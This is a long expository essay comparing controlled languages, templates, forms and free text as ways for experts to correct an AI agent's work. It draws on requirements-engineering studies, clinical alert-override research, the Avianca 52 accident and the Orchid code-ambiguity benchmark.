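An editor reports an error if the actor or the response is missing, and a sentence cannot have two responses. Rimay also has more detailed rules for what the parts can contain, although it permits free text in some places. The optional scope begins with "For", as in "For all dialysis patients". Veizaga and colleagues state that a "correct" Rimay sentence is only one whose words are in the right arrangement, so a rule that told the agent to delete every true reading could pass.

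*Requirement patterns* add guidance to a template. Each of the 37 patterns in Withall's book contains a template, a description of when to use the pattern, a list of the elements it needs, examples, and advice for the people who will build and test the result. A pattern may also list extra requirements for the writer to consider. In the potassium case, such a note could remind the specialist to explain how the agent should recognise a haemolysed sample, which the EARS version does not specify. Darif and colleagues consider patterns the most efficient of the techniques they reviewed, but they based this judgement on reading the studies and did not have people try the techniques to compare the results.

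### Sentences with a translation into logic

Words in a slot can still mean different things to different readers. Some languages also assign each sentence a logical formula. The 2025 paper *Developing controlled natural language for formal specification patterns using AI assistants* includes an unambiguous translation into logic in its definition of a controlled natural language. However, *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) points out that some controlled natural languages have no formal semantics, meaning they lack exact rules for determining what a sentence means.

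John Sowa's version of Aristotle's syllogisms is about as small as a language can be. It has four sentence patterns, and each has a fixed translation:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every A is a B | ∀x (A(x) → B(x)) |
| Some A is a B | ∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x)) |
| No A is a B | ¬∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x)) |
| Some A is not a B | ¬∀x (A(x) → B(x)) |

Here ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". The sentences are natural English and have only one meaning, but they can express little. They cannot even express that a reading belongs to a patient, because that is a relation between two things.

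Attempto Controlled English (ACE), which dates from 1996, covers far more. Kuhn gives the example "A customer owns a card that is invalid or that is damaged." In simplified form, its translation is

∃x ∃y (customer(x) ∧ card(y) ∧ owns(x, y) ∧ (invalid(y) ∨ damaged(y))).

So the sentence means that at least one customer owns at least one card that is invalid or damaged. In ordinary English, "a customer" sometimes means customers in general, as in "A customer deserves respect". In ACE, the sentence about the card can only mean that such a customer exists.

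ACE has similar rules for grammar that is ambiguous in English. It normally attaches a phrase such as "for the next 24 hours" to the verb, so a product that "shows the weather for the next 24 hours" spends the next 24 hours showing the weather. A writer who means a forecast has to word it differently. The sentence has only one meaning in ACE, even if the writer doesn't know the rule.

Konrad and Cheng created phrases for requirements on embedded systems, which are computers built into machines. Darif and colleagues quote several of these phrases, which correspond to formulas in *temporal logic*. This logic adds symbols for time: □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment".

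| Phrase | Formula |
|---|---|
| It is always the case that P holds | □P |
| It is never the case that P holds | □¬P |
| P eventually holds | ◇P |

If P stands for "the agent deletes a dialysis patient's potassium reading", □¬P means that the agent must never delete the reading. A program can then search the agent's log for a violation. The writer puts a time scope, such as "globally", "before" or "after", in front of the phrase.

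The scope can produce surprises. Consider the sentence "Before a specialist reviews the reading, it is never the case that the agent deletes it." Let R stand for the review and U for "until". The standard formula for a sentence of this kind is

◇R → (¬P U R).

Under the formula, *if* a review ever takes place, the agent must not delete the reading before then. If no review ever takes place, the agent may delete the reading at once. Most English speakers would probably take the sentence to forbid this. The formula is exact, but that doesn't help a specialist who believes the sentence means something else.

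### What a language gives up to become precise

Kuhn compares languages on four scales from 1 to 5, which together form the PENS scheme.

*Precision* is how much of the meaning a reader can get from the text alone, without context. In a language that scores 1, almost every sentence is vague or ambiguous. Programs can reliably interpret languages that score 3 or higher, and at 5 every text has exactly one meaning. *Expressiveness* is how much a language can state. A language that scores 5 can state anything people can communicate, while one that scores 1 lacks general statements about "every" member of a group, relations between things, or both. *Naturalness* is how much the language reads like ordinary English. *Simplicity* depends on how long an exact description of the language would be. A language scores 5 if the description fits on one page, 4 if it takes up to ten pages, and 3 if it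 takes more. Languages that nobody can describe completely score 1 or 2. Simplicity therefore doesn't measure how easy a language is for people, and English gets the lowest score.

English is P1E5N5S1 in Kuhn's notation and propositional logic is P5E1N1S5, the exact reverse. Most controlled languages lie in between.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
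| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Basic English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| US air traffic phraseology | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| SBVR Structured English (for business rules) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Formalized-English | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sowa's syllogisms | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| First-order logic | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

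Among the 100 controlled languages, the more precise ones tend to be less expressive (a rank correlation of −0.66, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and less natural (−0.67). They also tend to be simpler to describe (0.90), while more expressive languages tend to be harder to describe (−0.82). Kuhn assigned the ratings himself, and the correlations weight every language equally, whether it is an obscure academic project or used by a whole industry.

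The correlation of −0.66 allows exceptions. Formalized-English scores 5 for precision and 4 for expressiveness, but its phrases can be unnatural, such as "[bird with chrc a good health] can be agent of a flight". Every language that scores 5 for expressiveness, and so lets people say anything, scores only 1 or 2 for precision. These precision scores still hold even though today's language models interpret ordinary English far better than the programs of 2014, when Kuhn's survey was published. The scale measures what follows from the text alone, and a good guess from context doesn't change that.

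An argument from information theory suggests that the best choice depends on how much detail the writer wants to fix. *Position* (2026), which argues against replacing formal languages entirely with natural language, compares the lengths of descriptions. A formal description has to specify everything, so its length stays the same however many details matter to the writer. Prose can leave details out, but it takes extra words to explain specialised matters in everyday language. The two break even at a level of specificity

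σ\* = H(Y) + R_formal − Δ_trans,

where H(Y) is the information needed to pick out one exact result, R_formal is the redundancy of the formal notation and Δ_trans is the cost of putting specialised matters into everyday words. Take invented values of 100, 10 and 20, which make σ\* equal to 90. A request that fixes 30 units of detail costs at least 30 + 20 = 50 in prose, compared with 110 in the formal notation. A request that fixes 95 units costs at least 115 in prose, so the formal version is shorter.

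This argument fits the potassium example reasonably well. "Don't throw out the high potassiums" specifies very little and is best said in prose, whereas a full set of thresholds for every patient group and type of analyser would probably be shorter as a table or formula. But the argument covers only length, not how often a reader makes mistakes, and it assumes a single message with no discussion.

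### Air traffic phraseology and Avianca 52

Air traffic phraseology is far less ambiguous than ordinary English, but it scores only 2 for precision on Kuhn's PENS scales and can express very little. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prescribes more than 300 fixed sentence patterns, and controllers switch to ordinary English when none of them fits. Some phrases also have an agreed consequence, which is one of the phraseology's most useful features but is not measured by PENS. When a pilot declares an emergency, for example, controllers give that aircraft priority over other traffic.

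On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52, flying from Colombia to New York's Kennedy airport, ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Controllers had put the plane on hold three times, for a total of about an hour and a quarter. The first officer told them "I think we need priority" and later, after a failed attempt to land, that the plane was running out of fuel. The captain had told the first officer to say that they were in an emergency, and then asked whether the controllers knew. The first officer said yes, but had never used the word "emergency" on the radio.

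In its 1991 report on the accident, the US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and failing to communicate the emergency before the fuel ran out. It also listed the lack of standardised, understandable terms for minimum and emergency fuel states as a contributing factor. Because "priority" did not trigger an emergency procedure, controllers had to judge for themselves how serious the situation was, which they would not have had to do if the crew had said "emergency".

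The accident supports the use of fixed phrases, but it also shows that they fail when people paraphrase them. The captain had asked for a word that had a fixed response, and the first officer replaced it with phrases that may have seemed to mean the same thing. Someone correcting an AI agent could make the same substitution. Suppose the software around the agent halts all deletions when it receives the command "stop". A worried specialist who instead writes "I think we should be careful with these" would not trigger the halt.

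### Evidence that constraint helps

Most of the evidence on comprehension comes from human readers. Kuhn reports two studies from the 1990s in which an earlier version of Simplified Technical English significantly improved understanding, especially of complex texts and among non-native speakers. Other studies found improvements that were not statistically significant. A controlled language for crisis management helped most groups of readers in some circumstances, such as under stress. In a study by Kuhn, people understood ACE more quickly and easily than a common notation for ontologies, but experiments with a similar language, Rabbit, had mixed results.

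Machine translation provides some older evidence about how software handles constrained language. People corrected machine translations three or four times faster when the source text was written in PACE, a controlled language from the engine maker Perkins. A later study of a different controlled language found an average saving of 20%. Those translation programs were much weaker than current language models, so the gains may be smaller today.

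Templates also do well in comparisons. Darif and colleagues describe a study in which Großer and colleagues started from 249 free-text requirements from five projects and scored five template systems against 39 rules from standards and guidelines. Four of the five systems improved quality. MASTeR performed best, but the overall effects were similar in size. A follow-up, *Benchmarking requirement template systems* (2024), compared EARS, Adv-EARS, Boilerplates, MASTeR and SPIDER on appropriateness, usability and expressiveness. An earlier study cited in *ImReq* found that EARS eliminated wordiness and reduced complexity in industrial documents.

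These scores need some caution because a template can score well simply by having rules that resemble those used for marking. Guidelines for requirements recommend short sentences that name an actor and state one action, and templates produce such sentences. Hey and Frattini judged a supposed defect by whether it harms some later activity, and compliance with a guideline doesn't show that.

Darif and colleagues summarise a study by Kopczynska and colleagues in which 107 participants assessed a catalogue of templates for non-functional requirements, which describe qualities such as speed or security. The catalogue led to requirements that were more complete, clearer and easier to verify, and that took no longer to gather. Kopczynska and colleagues also examined 41 industrial projects and found that a catalogue needs little maintenance only once it is mature, which takes time. A hospital that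 wanted templates for correcting its data-cleaning agent would have to start with an immature catalogue, which would need more maintenance.

### What translation into a formal language reveals

Filling in a strict form may expose faults in the original idea. Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, tested this with 17 students at two German universities. Teams of two or three spent at least 100 hours turning a prose description of the Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet, into a detailed model. Each team used a different modelling language, such as UML, which describes a system in diagrams that follow strict rules. These languages are more formal than any template, and most came with software that could simulate the model.

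The description contained 57 known defects: 38 ambiguities, 13 omissions and 6 contradictions. Teams in Kaiserslautern could report problems to the description's author, who played the customer. On average they reported 39% of the omissions but only 14% of the ambiguities. An omission leaves a visible gap in the model, which has to specify what happens next. If a team picks one meaning of an ambiguous passage and carries on, there is no gap, and the researchers found in interviews that teams often hadn't noticed that more than one meaning was possible.

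Most of those unnoticed choices were correct. The Kaiserslautern teams resolved 57% of the ambiguities correctly without asking, but they got 20% wrong. In Munich, where holidays left too little time for questions, teams got 37% wrong. Frattini and colleagues give these percentages for ambiguous pronouns, but the original experiment counted ambiguities of every kind. The groups also used different languages, so the lack of a customer may not explain the whole difference.

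The students were translating someone else's prose, which is also what an AI agent does when it fills in a form from an expert's message. The form may reveal that the expert said nothing about patients who are not on dialysis, but it is much less likely to reveal that the agent has misunderstood "these". The experiment also included only omissions that students could find without specialist knowledge. A missing fact about haemolysis would be much harder for them to spot. The researchers recommend checking the prose for ambiguities before formalising it, and involving the customer during the work.

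### A language that its users must learn

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue that a controlled natural language is, for practical purposes, a formal language. They are discussing what models have to write, but the same applies to people. An English speaker can read an ACE sentence without training, but writing one is harder because the writer has to know which ordinary sentences ACE rejects and which it accepts with an unexpected meaning.

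People find it hard to drop habits from everyday English when they write in a constrained language. Those who wrote programs in Linguine instinctively used passive voice, adverbs and conditions in an unusual order, none of which its grammar recognised. The developers could add these constructions, but each addition risks bringing back ambiguity. Language models have a similar problem. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave 24 models a tiny language for logical proofs, with the complete rules and several examples in the prompt. Only three models scored above 80% on simple problems until the researchers allowed for minor slips. Some models invented brackets, and others used syntax from languages they had been trained on.

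People who try controlled languages are often optimistic about learning them. *HM-Req* (2026) presents one for writing requirements on systems that monitor people, and 16 of its 17 participants agreed that it would be easy to learn. Fourteen thought it at least quite likely to prevent misunderstandings, but nobody measured how many it prevented. The developers of ACE were more guarded in an early paper, *Specifying Logic Programs in Controlled Natural Language* (1995). They expected most success with trained users willing to work at writing clearly. A busy specialist who corrects an agent twice a month may not fit that description.

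Even a trained writer may find that a constrained language has no way to say something. Veizaga and colleagues built Rimay's grammar from 2,755 requirements in 11 financial documents, then tested it on four new ones. The grammar could express 405 of the 460 requirements in them, or 88%. That is a good result for a fixed grammar, but about one requirement in eight did not fit, and an analyst writing in Rimay might manage to express fewer. Corrections may well be harder to cover than financial requirements, since experts often include doubts and reasons.

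Many controlled languages have been proposed, but the evidence for them is limited. Darif and colleagues state early in their review that controlled languages have been proven to improve requirements, but their figures support a more cautious claim. Of the 133 studies, 25% reported no validation and another 35% offered only worked examples. Only 24% included an industrial case study, and these covered between 16 and 2,231 requirements. Only 21 studies reported that a company had adopted the approach, and 51% provided a tool. Twenty-three studies used a domain vocabulary to control what goes into the slots, so most of the others have the weakness that Veizaga and colleagues see in EARS.

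EARS, which many companies use, is the clearest exception to the low adoption of constrained languages. It is also one of the least restrictive, with a handful of keywords and almost no control over the rest of the sentence, which may be part of its appeal. Newer projects such as CNL-P apply controlled language to prompts for language models.

Software can reduce how much of a constrained language analysts have to learn. Veizaga, Shin and Briand built a tool called Paska that lets analysts write ordinary prose, marks signs of poor quality ("smells") in it and suggests a suitable Rimay pattern. In a test on 2,725 financial requirements, 89% of the problems Paska marked were real, and it found 89% of those identified by human annotators. Its suggested patterns were right 96% of the time. The analyst still has to rewrite the sentence, and the evaluation did not test whether the rewritten versions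 kept the original meaning.

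## What experts need to say that fixed forms leave out

Veizaga and colleagues tested Rimay's coverage on finished requirements, whose writers had presumably settled most of their doubts. An expert who objects to an AI agent's work may still be thinking. Besides a command, the objection can contain a reason, exceptions, signs of how sure the expert is, a doubt not yet turned into a rule, and a complaint that the agent has sorted the cases into the wrong categories.

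### The parts of an objection

The kidney specialist's message about potassium contains all of these parts in 19 words. The table shows what happens to each part in the template sentence ("When a dialysis patient's potassium reading exceeds 7.0 mmol/L, the agent shall keep the reading") and in the form with named fields.

| Part | In the message | In the template | In the named fields |
|---|---|---|---|
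| Command | "Don't throw out the high potassiums" | Kept | Kept |
| Reason | "dialysis patients can really run that high" | Reduced to a condition | Kept |
| Exception | "though some of these look haemolysed" | Lost | Kept |
| Confidence | "can really" and "look" | Lost | Partly kept, because the boxes accept free text |
| Unsettled doubt | No decision about the haemolysed samples | Lost | Replaced with a decision, "Flag for review" |
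| Challenge to the categories | A high number doesn't prove that a reading is false | Lost | Hinted at under "Reason" |

The reason matters most in cases that nobody mentioned. A patient whose kidneys are failing but who hasn't started dialysis can also have a true reading above 7.0. An agent that has been told why the specialist wants to keep the dialysis readings might keep this one too, or at least ask about it. An agent given only the template sentence would have no basis for doing either.

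The specialist is also more certain of some things than others, using "can really" for firm medical knowledge about dialysis patients and "look" for an impression of a few samples. A designer could add a confidence scale to the form, but a single scale for the whole correction would force the specialist to average the two levels of confidence.

An expert's objection to the categories themselves is the hardest thing to fit into a form. The agent classified readings as plausible or erroneous by size alone, but the specialist's facts imply that size alone can't separate the two. The template keeps the cutoff at 7.0 and exempts one group of patients. A form with a box for "correct upper limit" would be even worse, because the specialist could only enter a different number.

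### Knowledge that stays unsaid

Experts also leave things out without noticing. Ferrari and colleagues define tacit knowledge as relevant knowledge that a customer has but does not pass on to the analyst, for any reason. This includes both the knowledge that experts cannot inspect, which Nuseibeh and Easterbrook describe, and facts that an expert could easily state but thinks unimportant. For example, an art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. The historian knew that many pictures in specialist photo libraries existed only on paper, but didn't think this mattered, and mentioned it only when the analyst asked which digital format the pictures were in.

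Sometimes the missing fact is a condition. In slides about this research, Ferrari gives the example of a customer who wanted a train to stop within 50 metres of passing a red signal. A train at full speed needs hundreds of metres to stop. The customer meant trains in shunting mode, which travel at no more than 30 km/h, but hadn't said so.

Ferrari and colleagues also give a formal definition, adapted from earlier work by Gervasi and others. Let c be the customer, a the analyst, k what the customer says and k\* a related piece of knowledge that stays unsaid. Then

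tacit(k\*) = relevant(k\*) ∧ accessible_c(k\*) ∧ ¬expressible_c(k\*) ∧ articulated_c(k) ∧ ¬accessible_a(k\*).

The customer has k\*, which matters to the project, but can't express it properly or in full. The customer says k instead, and the analyst can't work out k\* from k. In the potassium example, k could be "some of these look haemolysed" and k\* would be whatever lets the specialist recognise such a sample. The remark describes that skill poorly but shows that it exists.

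### What unclear phrases revealed in interviews

Ferrari and colleagues based their account on 34 practice interviews in which people played customers with an idea for new software. Eleven of the customers were experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and statistics, and seven were software engineers. The same analyst conducted every interview and noted anything that seemed unclear. The researchers extracted 232 unclear fragments of speech from the notes and recordings and developed four categories of ambiguity.

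| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclarity | The analyst finds no meaning, or none that fits what they already know | An app should recolour the walls of a room "taking light into account" |
| Multiple understanding | Several meanings fit, and the analyst notices | A dashboard should cover "specific areas", which could be places or topics |
| Incorrect disambiguation | The analyst picks one meaning, and it is wrong | A baby swing's movement should "change"; the analyst thinks of its frequency, but the customer means its direction |
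| Correct disambiguation | Several meanings are possible, but only the right one fits | Someone goes to the "bank" to open an account |

Categories such as "correct disambiguation" and "incorrect disambiguation" describe what happens in the listener's mind, whereas terms such as "lexical" and "syntactic" describe where in the sentence an ambiguity comes from. An incorrect disambiguation that the analyst does not notice is a silent misreading. The researchers include correct disambiguation for completeness but could not observe it, because the conversation continues without interruption.

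According to Ferrari and colleagues, an analyst first interprets a remark and then checks whether the interpretation fits the customer's goals, the earlier requirements, the facts of the field and a rough mental design of the software. If it fits poorly, the analyst asks a question, and the answer often contains something new. One customer wanted an app that showed how long a bus would take to arrive, and also where the bus was. The analyst couldn't see why anyone would need the location, so the customer explained a goal that had not come up before. The location would show whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, in which case the user could choose another means of transport.

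An analyst's question can bring out something the customer had not worked out. A physician wanted software to identify skin diseases and said its purpose was to prevent unnecessary referrals to dermatologists. Later the physician described general practitioners who had prescribed an antihistamine when the patient needed an antibiotic. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. The physician hesitated for ten seconds, then decided that the main aim was to help general practitioners recognise when a disease could be severe. A form with a "Purpose" box, filled in at the start, would have recorded the wrong purpose.

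Among the fragments from experts in other fields, 61% led to tacit knowledge about the field itself, such as its rules and procedures, 12% brought up matters that neither side had known about, and only 4% led to nothing new. Among the fragments from software engineers, 59% led to discoveries about requirements, 16% brought up matters that neither side had known about, and 9% led to nothing. The researchers classified the fragments themselves and warn against treating these percentages as proof of their theory.

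The sample also contains only ambiguities that somebody noticed, mostly during the interview. A misreading that nobody noticed could have hidden just as much knowledge. Such misreadings may be common, since in a later exploratory study by Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues, the analysts missed 46% of the ambiguities, which people reviewing the interviews found.

Several customers also used everyday words for things that had no name yet, which Ferrari and colleagues call *meaning migration*. One wanted to operate a windscreen wiper by "tap control". The analyst imagined a driver tapping with a finger, until the customer said they didn't want to use their hands. The customer meant making a tapping sound with the voice. A fixed vocabulary would have no entry for the new idea, so the customer would have to choose the nearest existing term, and the analyst might never hear the odd word that revealed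 the misunderstanding.

### When ambiguity is useful

Gervasi and Zowghi (2010), in *On the Role of Ambiguity in RE* (requirements engineering), argue that it is too simple to treat ambiguity as merely a defect to avoid at all costs. They distinguish several types by their causes and their effects on development, to help engineers detect, mark and handle them.

In one of the interviews, a customer wanted an application "connected to a social network". This could mean that the application should have its own social network or that it should link to existing ones. When the analyst asked which, the customer said "both", so the ambiguous phrase was accurate. If a form had allowed only one of the two meanings, the customer would have had to leave out half of the request.

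An open phrase can also leave a decision for later, as one did in the cancelled Dutch project. The specialist may have said nothing about haemolysed samples for a similar reason, since a sensible decision might depend on how many there are. A form could offer an option such as "not decided yet", as long as the designer also specifies what the agent does in the meantime. Leaving those rows untouched would be safer than deleting them.

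### Four ways to correct a video description

Interviews show what people can express in conversation, but not how free text compares with a form. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* with people who checked written descriptions of short video clips. Each person used only one of four methods. Suppose the description is "Person carries bags of books up the stairs", but the video shows paper towels.

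| Method | Possible correction |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | Answer "No" |
| Error selection | Mark "bags of books" as wrong |
| Error correction | Replace "bags of books" with "paper towels" |
| Free text | Write "Person carries paper towels up the stairs" |

Participants had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips. Half of the descriptions were correct, 25% contained one error, 15% contained two and 10% were completely wrong. The researchers excluded 13 people whose average quality score was below 60%, which left 136 with a median age of 20. The main analysis covered only the descriptions with errors.

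To measure quality, the researchers divided each description into n components, such as the person, action, object and place, and calculated

Q = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n,

where δ is 1 if the participant correctly kept, changed or removed a component and 0 otherwise. Someone who corrected the object but overlooked a wrong place in a description with four components would score 3/4. A yes/no answer scored either 0 or 1. In the error-correction and free-text groups, people could score more than 1 by adding accurate details.

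Yes/no answers were the fastest, followed by error selection. Error correction, which meant finding and replacing the wrong words, and free text, which meant typing a whole sentence, took the longest, with no significant difference between them. Free text had significantly higher quality than each of the other methods over the whole session.

That advantage disappeared in the final quarter of the session, when the quality of free text fell below that of error selection and error correction. By then, people using free text had become faster than those replacing individual words. The researchers suspect that tired or bored participants wrote less carefully. The two methods that directed attention to particular words produced steadier work.

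The scoring somewhat favoured free text, because extra details earned extra points. But the task did little to test free text's main strengths, because participants only had to state what the video showed and never had to explain a reason or express a doubt. They also received course credit and had no stake in the result. A specialist who objects to one table of blood tests is probably more like a participant at the start of the session than one at the end.

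Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two models to judge whether descriptions matched their videos. Free text led to accuracies of 90% and 75%, compared with 84% and 68% for error correction. These figures come from only 10 test clips, so they are weak evidence about which method is better. A further trial, in which a language model rewrote the restricted feedback as prose before training, gives better evidence of what a restricted form loses. For error correction, accuracy rose slightly on one model and from 68% to 82% on the other. For yes/no answers, it fell on both, in one case from 65% to 26%, because the language model had only a "no" to expand and often made up a plausible but wrong account of the error.

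### Why doctors override alerts

Hospital software alerts doctors to problems such as a possible interaction between two prescribed drugs. A doctor who disagrees can override the alert and may give a reason. This reason is close to a correction because it often explains why the software's advice was wrong.

Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, examined the free-text reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts at Partners HealthCare in Boston. The comments averaged 25 characters and were often bad-tempered, and nobody was using them to repair the alerts. Over almost two years, 282 alert rules had fired, and 120 of them had received at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules and checked them against the patients' records and the rule's logic. They found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 ignored important information.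 These 75 rules made up 27% of the 282, and the true share could be higher because the researchers didn't investigate rules with fewer than ten comments.

One of the broken rules warned doctors when a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had a potassium level below 3.0 or no potassium test in the past 90 days. Doctors objected that the patients had been tested and had normal levels. The rule was firing whenever the potassium field contained text such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospital's team repaired it, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

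Other comments revealed rules with badly defined categories. One rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the database classified carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker" and the rule didn't include that class. Another rule asked for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, even if they used it only as eye drops. A menu of override reasons might have let doctors choose "inaccurate warning", but a comment such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" shows why the warning was wrong.

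The wording of the comments was more useful for finding faulty rules than their number. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often doctors commented on them, 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or so expected from a random ranking. When they ranked the rules by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested annoyance, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. A classifier trained on labelled comments found 17.

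Unlike the study by Aaron and colleagues, *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides* (Seidling, Paterno and colleagues, 2010) compared free text with a menu. It covered two hospital prescribing systems that used the same database of drug interactions, one with a list of override reasons and the other with a text box. Over a year and 15,636 alerts, the reasons from the two systems matched in only 46% of cases. Doctors with the text box gave many reasons not on the list, and often explained why they thought an alert was inappropriate. Differences between the doctors or patients at the two sites could explain some of the gap.

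Menus can also produce misleading answers. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the lists of reasons prescribers could choose for overriding these alerts at 10 US sites. They found 177 different reasons, with 3 to 100 at each site. Half had nothing to do with drug interactions, largely because many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert. Prescribers still chose these irrelevant reasons, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", 84,911 times. The most popular type of reason, a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions, was available at only five sites. The totals therefore partly reflect what each menu offered.

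A menu can also lack options for saying that the alert is wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The override options were to repeat the measurement, order a different dose, talk to the patient, review the chart or choose "other". In 98 free-text comments, common themes included patients who could not tolerate the recommended drug and doctors who disagreed with the recommendation, neither of which had its own option.

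### The case for forms

Many people given a text box write nothing useful in it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff entered free text for fewer than 0.5% of them, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides in primary care, doctors chose "other" 98 times but explained why only 18 times. Menus don't solve this problem either. At the Saudi hospitals, staff gave no reason for 38% of overrides, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which leaves out why the physician approved it.

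Free text can also be vague and inconsistent. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), who designed a replacement for the text box, report that pharmacists often find prescribers' override reasons ambiguous. In the study by Seidling and colleagues, doctors wrote in 209 different ways that they would monitor the patient as recommended. A simple program might count these as 209 different reasons, while with a menu they would all be recorded under one option.

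Language models have weakened this objection. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had GPT-4 summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts and asked two physicians to do the same. Five experts then rated the summaries without knowing which ones GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's summaries scored higher for completeness (3.4 out of 5, against 2.7) and about the same for clarity, accuracy and usefulness. The experts reported no invented content. But 3.4 is a middling score, and a summary of common themes could leave out the single comment that identifies a fault. Newer models would probably do better.

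The best argument for forms is that they can prompt people for facts they would otherwise omit. The railway customer might have remembered shunting mode if the requirement had begun "While [state]", as an EARS sentence can. Kopczynska and colleagues also found that a catalogue of templates made requirements more complete. But prompts only help with omissions the designer foresaw, and few designers would think to ask whether the agent has misunderstood what an error is.

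A menu can include a comment box, but this can cause trouble if the comment contradicts the menu choice. SNOMED International's *6.2 structured data entry*, guidance on using a system of medical codes, permits free text that adds detail to a code but not text that negates or modifies it. Suppose the specialist chooses "Keep" and adds "unless the sample is haemolysed". A program that reads only the menu choice would keep the false readings too. The word "though" in the original message introduces this kind of change.

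### Which form suits which objection

The choice depends mainly on how much the expert has already settled.

| Objection | Potassium example | Suitable form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many quick judgements | Check whether each of 300 deleted rows was really an error | Yes/no or error selection | Speed |
| A wrong value with a known replacement | This reading should be 5.7, not 7.5 | Error correction | Steady quality over a long session |
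| A settled rule | Flag every sample whose haemolysis index exceeds an agreed limit | Template or named fields | Prompts for conditions and exceptions |
| A doubt without a rule | Some of these samples look haemolysed | Free text | Leaves a clue that someone can follow up |
| A challenge to the categories | A high reading isn't necessarily an error | Free text | A menu is unlikely to include the missing category |

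An objection can move up this table as the expert thinks about it. A template is a good way to record a haemolysis limit once the specialist and the laboratory have agreed on it. But experts may not know at the start which kind of objection they have. The physician with the skin-disease software thought the purpose was settled and then changed it. A system that accepts only templates could lock in the earlier version.

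Free text is worth collecting only if somebody reads it. After the study at Partners HealthCare, the team that maintained the alerts began to receive a daily email of every new override comment, with the cranky ones highlighted.

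## How language models act on unclear instructions

A language model writes in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats. Suppose someone asks for a program that returns a list "filtered by" a threshold, an example from Yang and colleagues. The program could keep the items above the threshold or the items below it. The model has to write either ">" or "<=", and what it writes afterwards has to fit that choice. The finished program doesn't show that the request had a second meaning.

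Models sometimes hedge, refuse or ask questions when a query is underspecified, as chat systems did in research cited by *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. But they usually respond to an unclear request for code by writing code.

Because the model picks tokens partly at random, it may choose a different reading the next time. Suppose that it keeps the items above the threshold with probability 0.7 and the items below it with probability 0.3. Two runs then disagree with probability

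2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42,

and five runs all agree with probability

0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.17.

Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in this example it would keep the items above the threshold every time, which would be wrong if the user wanted those below. Some variation remains even at zero. When Villamizar and colleagues had GPT-4o write the same card game five times at that setting from clear requirements, the programs passed 72.5% of the tests on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

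### The Orchid experiments

Yang and colleagues built Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 single-function programming tasks, to measure how much ambiguity harms generated code. They took the task descriptions from two existing benchmarks, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, and produced four ambiguous versions of each (lexical, syntactic, semantic and vague). DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting and the first round of checks. People then spent over 246 hours individually checking only 1,312 of the 5,216 versions. They kept a version only if the original meaning was still plausible and another plausible reading would lead to a different program.

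Six models wrote five programs for each description. A program counted as correct if it passed the tests for the original task, so one that perfectly implemented the other reading still failed. The table gives the results for the 164 HumanEval+ tasks. The second column shows the percentage of programs that were correct when the wording was clear, and the others show the change in percentage points.

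| Model | Clear wording | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 33.7 | −4.4 | −2.9 | −2.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 69.2 | −6.6 | −3.8 | −2.9 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −7.1 | −11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 76.7 | −8.7 | −31.1 | −2.4 | −8.8 |
| GPT-4 | 72.7 | −8.8 | −3.7 | −6.3 | −12.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −4.0 | −4.4 |

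Vagueness did the most harm to every model here except Claude 3.5. On the largest group of tasks, 976 from BigCodeBench, semantic ambiguity did the most harm to all six models. The most harmful type of unclear instruction therefore seems to depend on the task.

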